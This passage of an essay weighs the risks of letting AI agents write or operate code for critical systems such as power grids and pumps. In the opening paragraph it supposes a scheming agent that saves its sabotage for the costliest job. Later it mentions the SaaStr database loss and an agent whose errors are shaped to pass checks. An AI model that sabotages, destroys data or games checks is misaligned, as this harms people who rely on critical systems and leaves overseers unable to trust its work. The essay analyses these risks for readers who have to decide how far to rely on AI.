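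Even the last row of the table may understate the risk from a scheming agent. The rule treats the chance of a fault and the damage as separate numbers, but a schemer could save its sabotage for the job where the damage would be greatest. Released models show little sign of this. The possibility hardly matters for a hobby website, but for a power grid even a small chance of such sabotage could outweigh any plausible saving.

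### Keeping AI out, or leaving human faults in

The main argument for keeping AI out of critical systems is that no one can guarantee its reliability. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a March 2026 report for the New Lines Institute, a US think tank, Carchidi argues that even the most capable models cannot be trusted without human supervision where a failure would cause harm. Carchidi says safety-critical systems need outputs that are both accurate and consistent, and that higher benchmark scores guarantee neither. Carchidi recommends spending $1.5 billion over five years on hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit rules. Mary Cummings, a defence analyst cited in the report, would bar generative AI from any role in controlling weapons.

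This argument is much stronger against letting a model make live decisions than against using code that a model has written. A model may give different answers to the same question, but a finished program can be made to behave the same way every time, and engineers can inspect it, test it and sometimes prove properties of it before anyone depends on it. Models have also improved since March, but better average performance doesn't provide the guarantee that Carchidi asks for.

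After losing a database in 2025, SaaStr drew a more moderate conclusion. It recommended using agents for prototypes and less important applications, keeping traditional methods for critical ones, and expanding an agent's access only as the agent proves reliable. The cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik, interviewed by Rogelberg about Amazon, thinks companies can't avoid AI and objects only to "speed for its own sake". He wants them to avoid both becoming obsolete and "blowing up businesses" through careless use.

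Some engineers want to delegate much more. The software developer Boris Tane argues that agents should respond first when a live system fails, and should call a person only when they can't solve the problem. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein compares this to putting an automatic controller in charge of the system, and points out that the controller would itself be among the most complex software ever built. The delegation rule gives another reason for caution, because an agent repairing an outage needs power over the live system when nobody has much time to check its work. Tane's plan also relies on the agent to recognise when a problem is beyond its ability, which the agent at PocketOS failed to do. A safer start would be to let the agent diagnose the fault and make only repairs that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a server.

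The best argument for allowing AI in high-stakes work is that people make dangerous mistakes too. The rule as stated counts every fault that escapes from the agent's work, as if a person would leave none. A fairer rule would count only the agent's added risk compared with a person. If a person would leave an escaped fault in 0.15% of these jobs and an agent in 0.2%, the added risk is 0.05 percentage points, and the break-even damage rises from $750,000 to $3 million. If the person's rate were 0.3%, the agent would be the safer choice, and greater potential damage would strengthen the case for using it.

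It is uncertain whether agents already write critical code more safely than people do. In the open-source projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, agents' changes needed fixes more often than human ones. But agents have improved since then, and results from ordinary open-source projects are a poor guide to how agents would perform on pump controllers. If an agent's errors are shaped to pass the check, its measured error rate will also be lower than its real one.

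Woodruff uses human failures to argue for more caution. In November 2026, seven organisations had major outages within five days, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. According to Woodruff, people had designed, written, reviewed and tested all of the failed systems. Woodruff suggests that if the best human process still lets through faults of that size, this is a bad time to weaken it by accepting code that nobody has read. But the same outages show that refusing AI would leave serious faults in place.

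Using AI to search for faults in human-written code avoids much of this dispute. A person can confirm each reported fault before changing anything, so a false alarm mostly wastes time, and any fault the AI misses was already there. The main danger is automation bias among the people who still check the code. A hospital supplier that keeps its engineers' checks in place could benefit from an AI reviewer now, even if it would not yet let an agent write the code that controls a pump.
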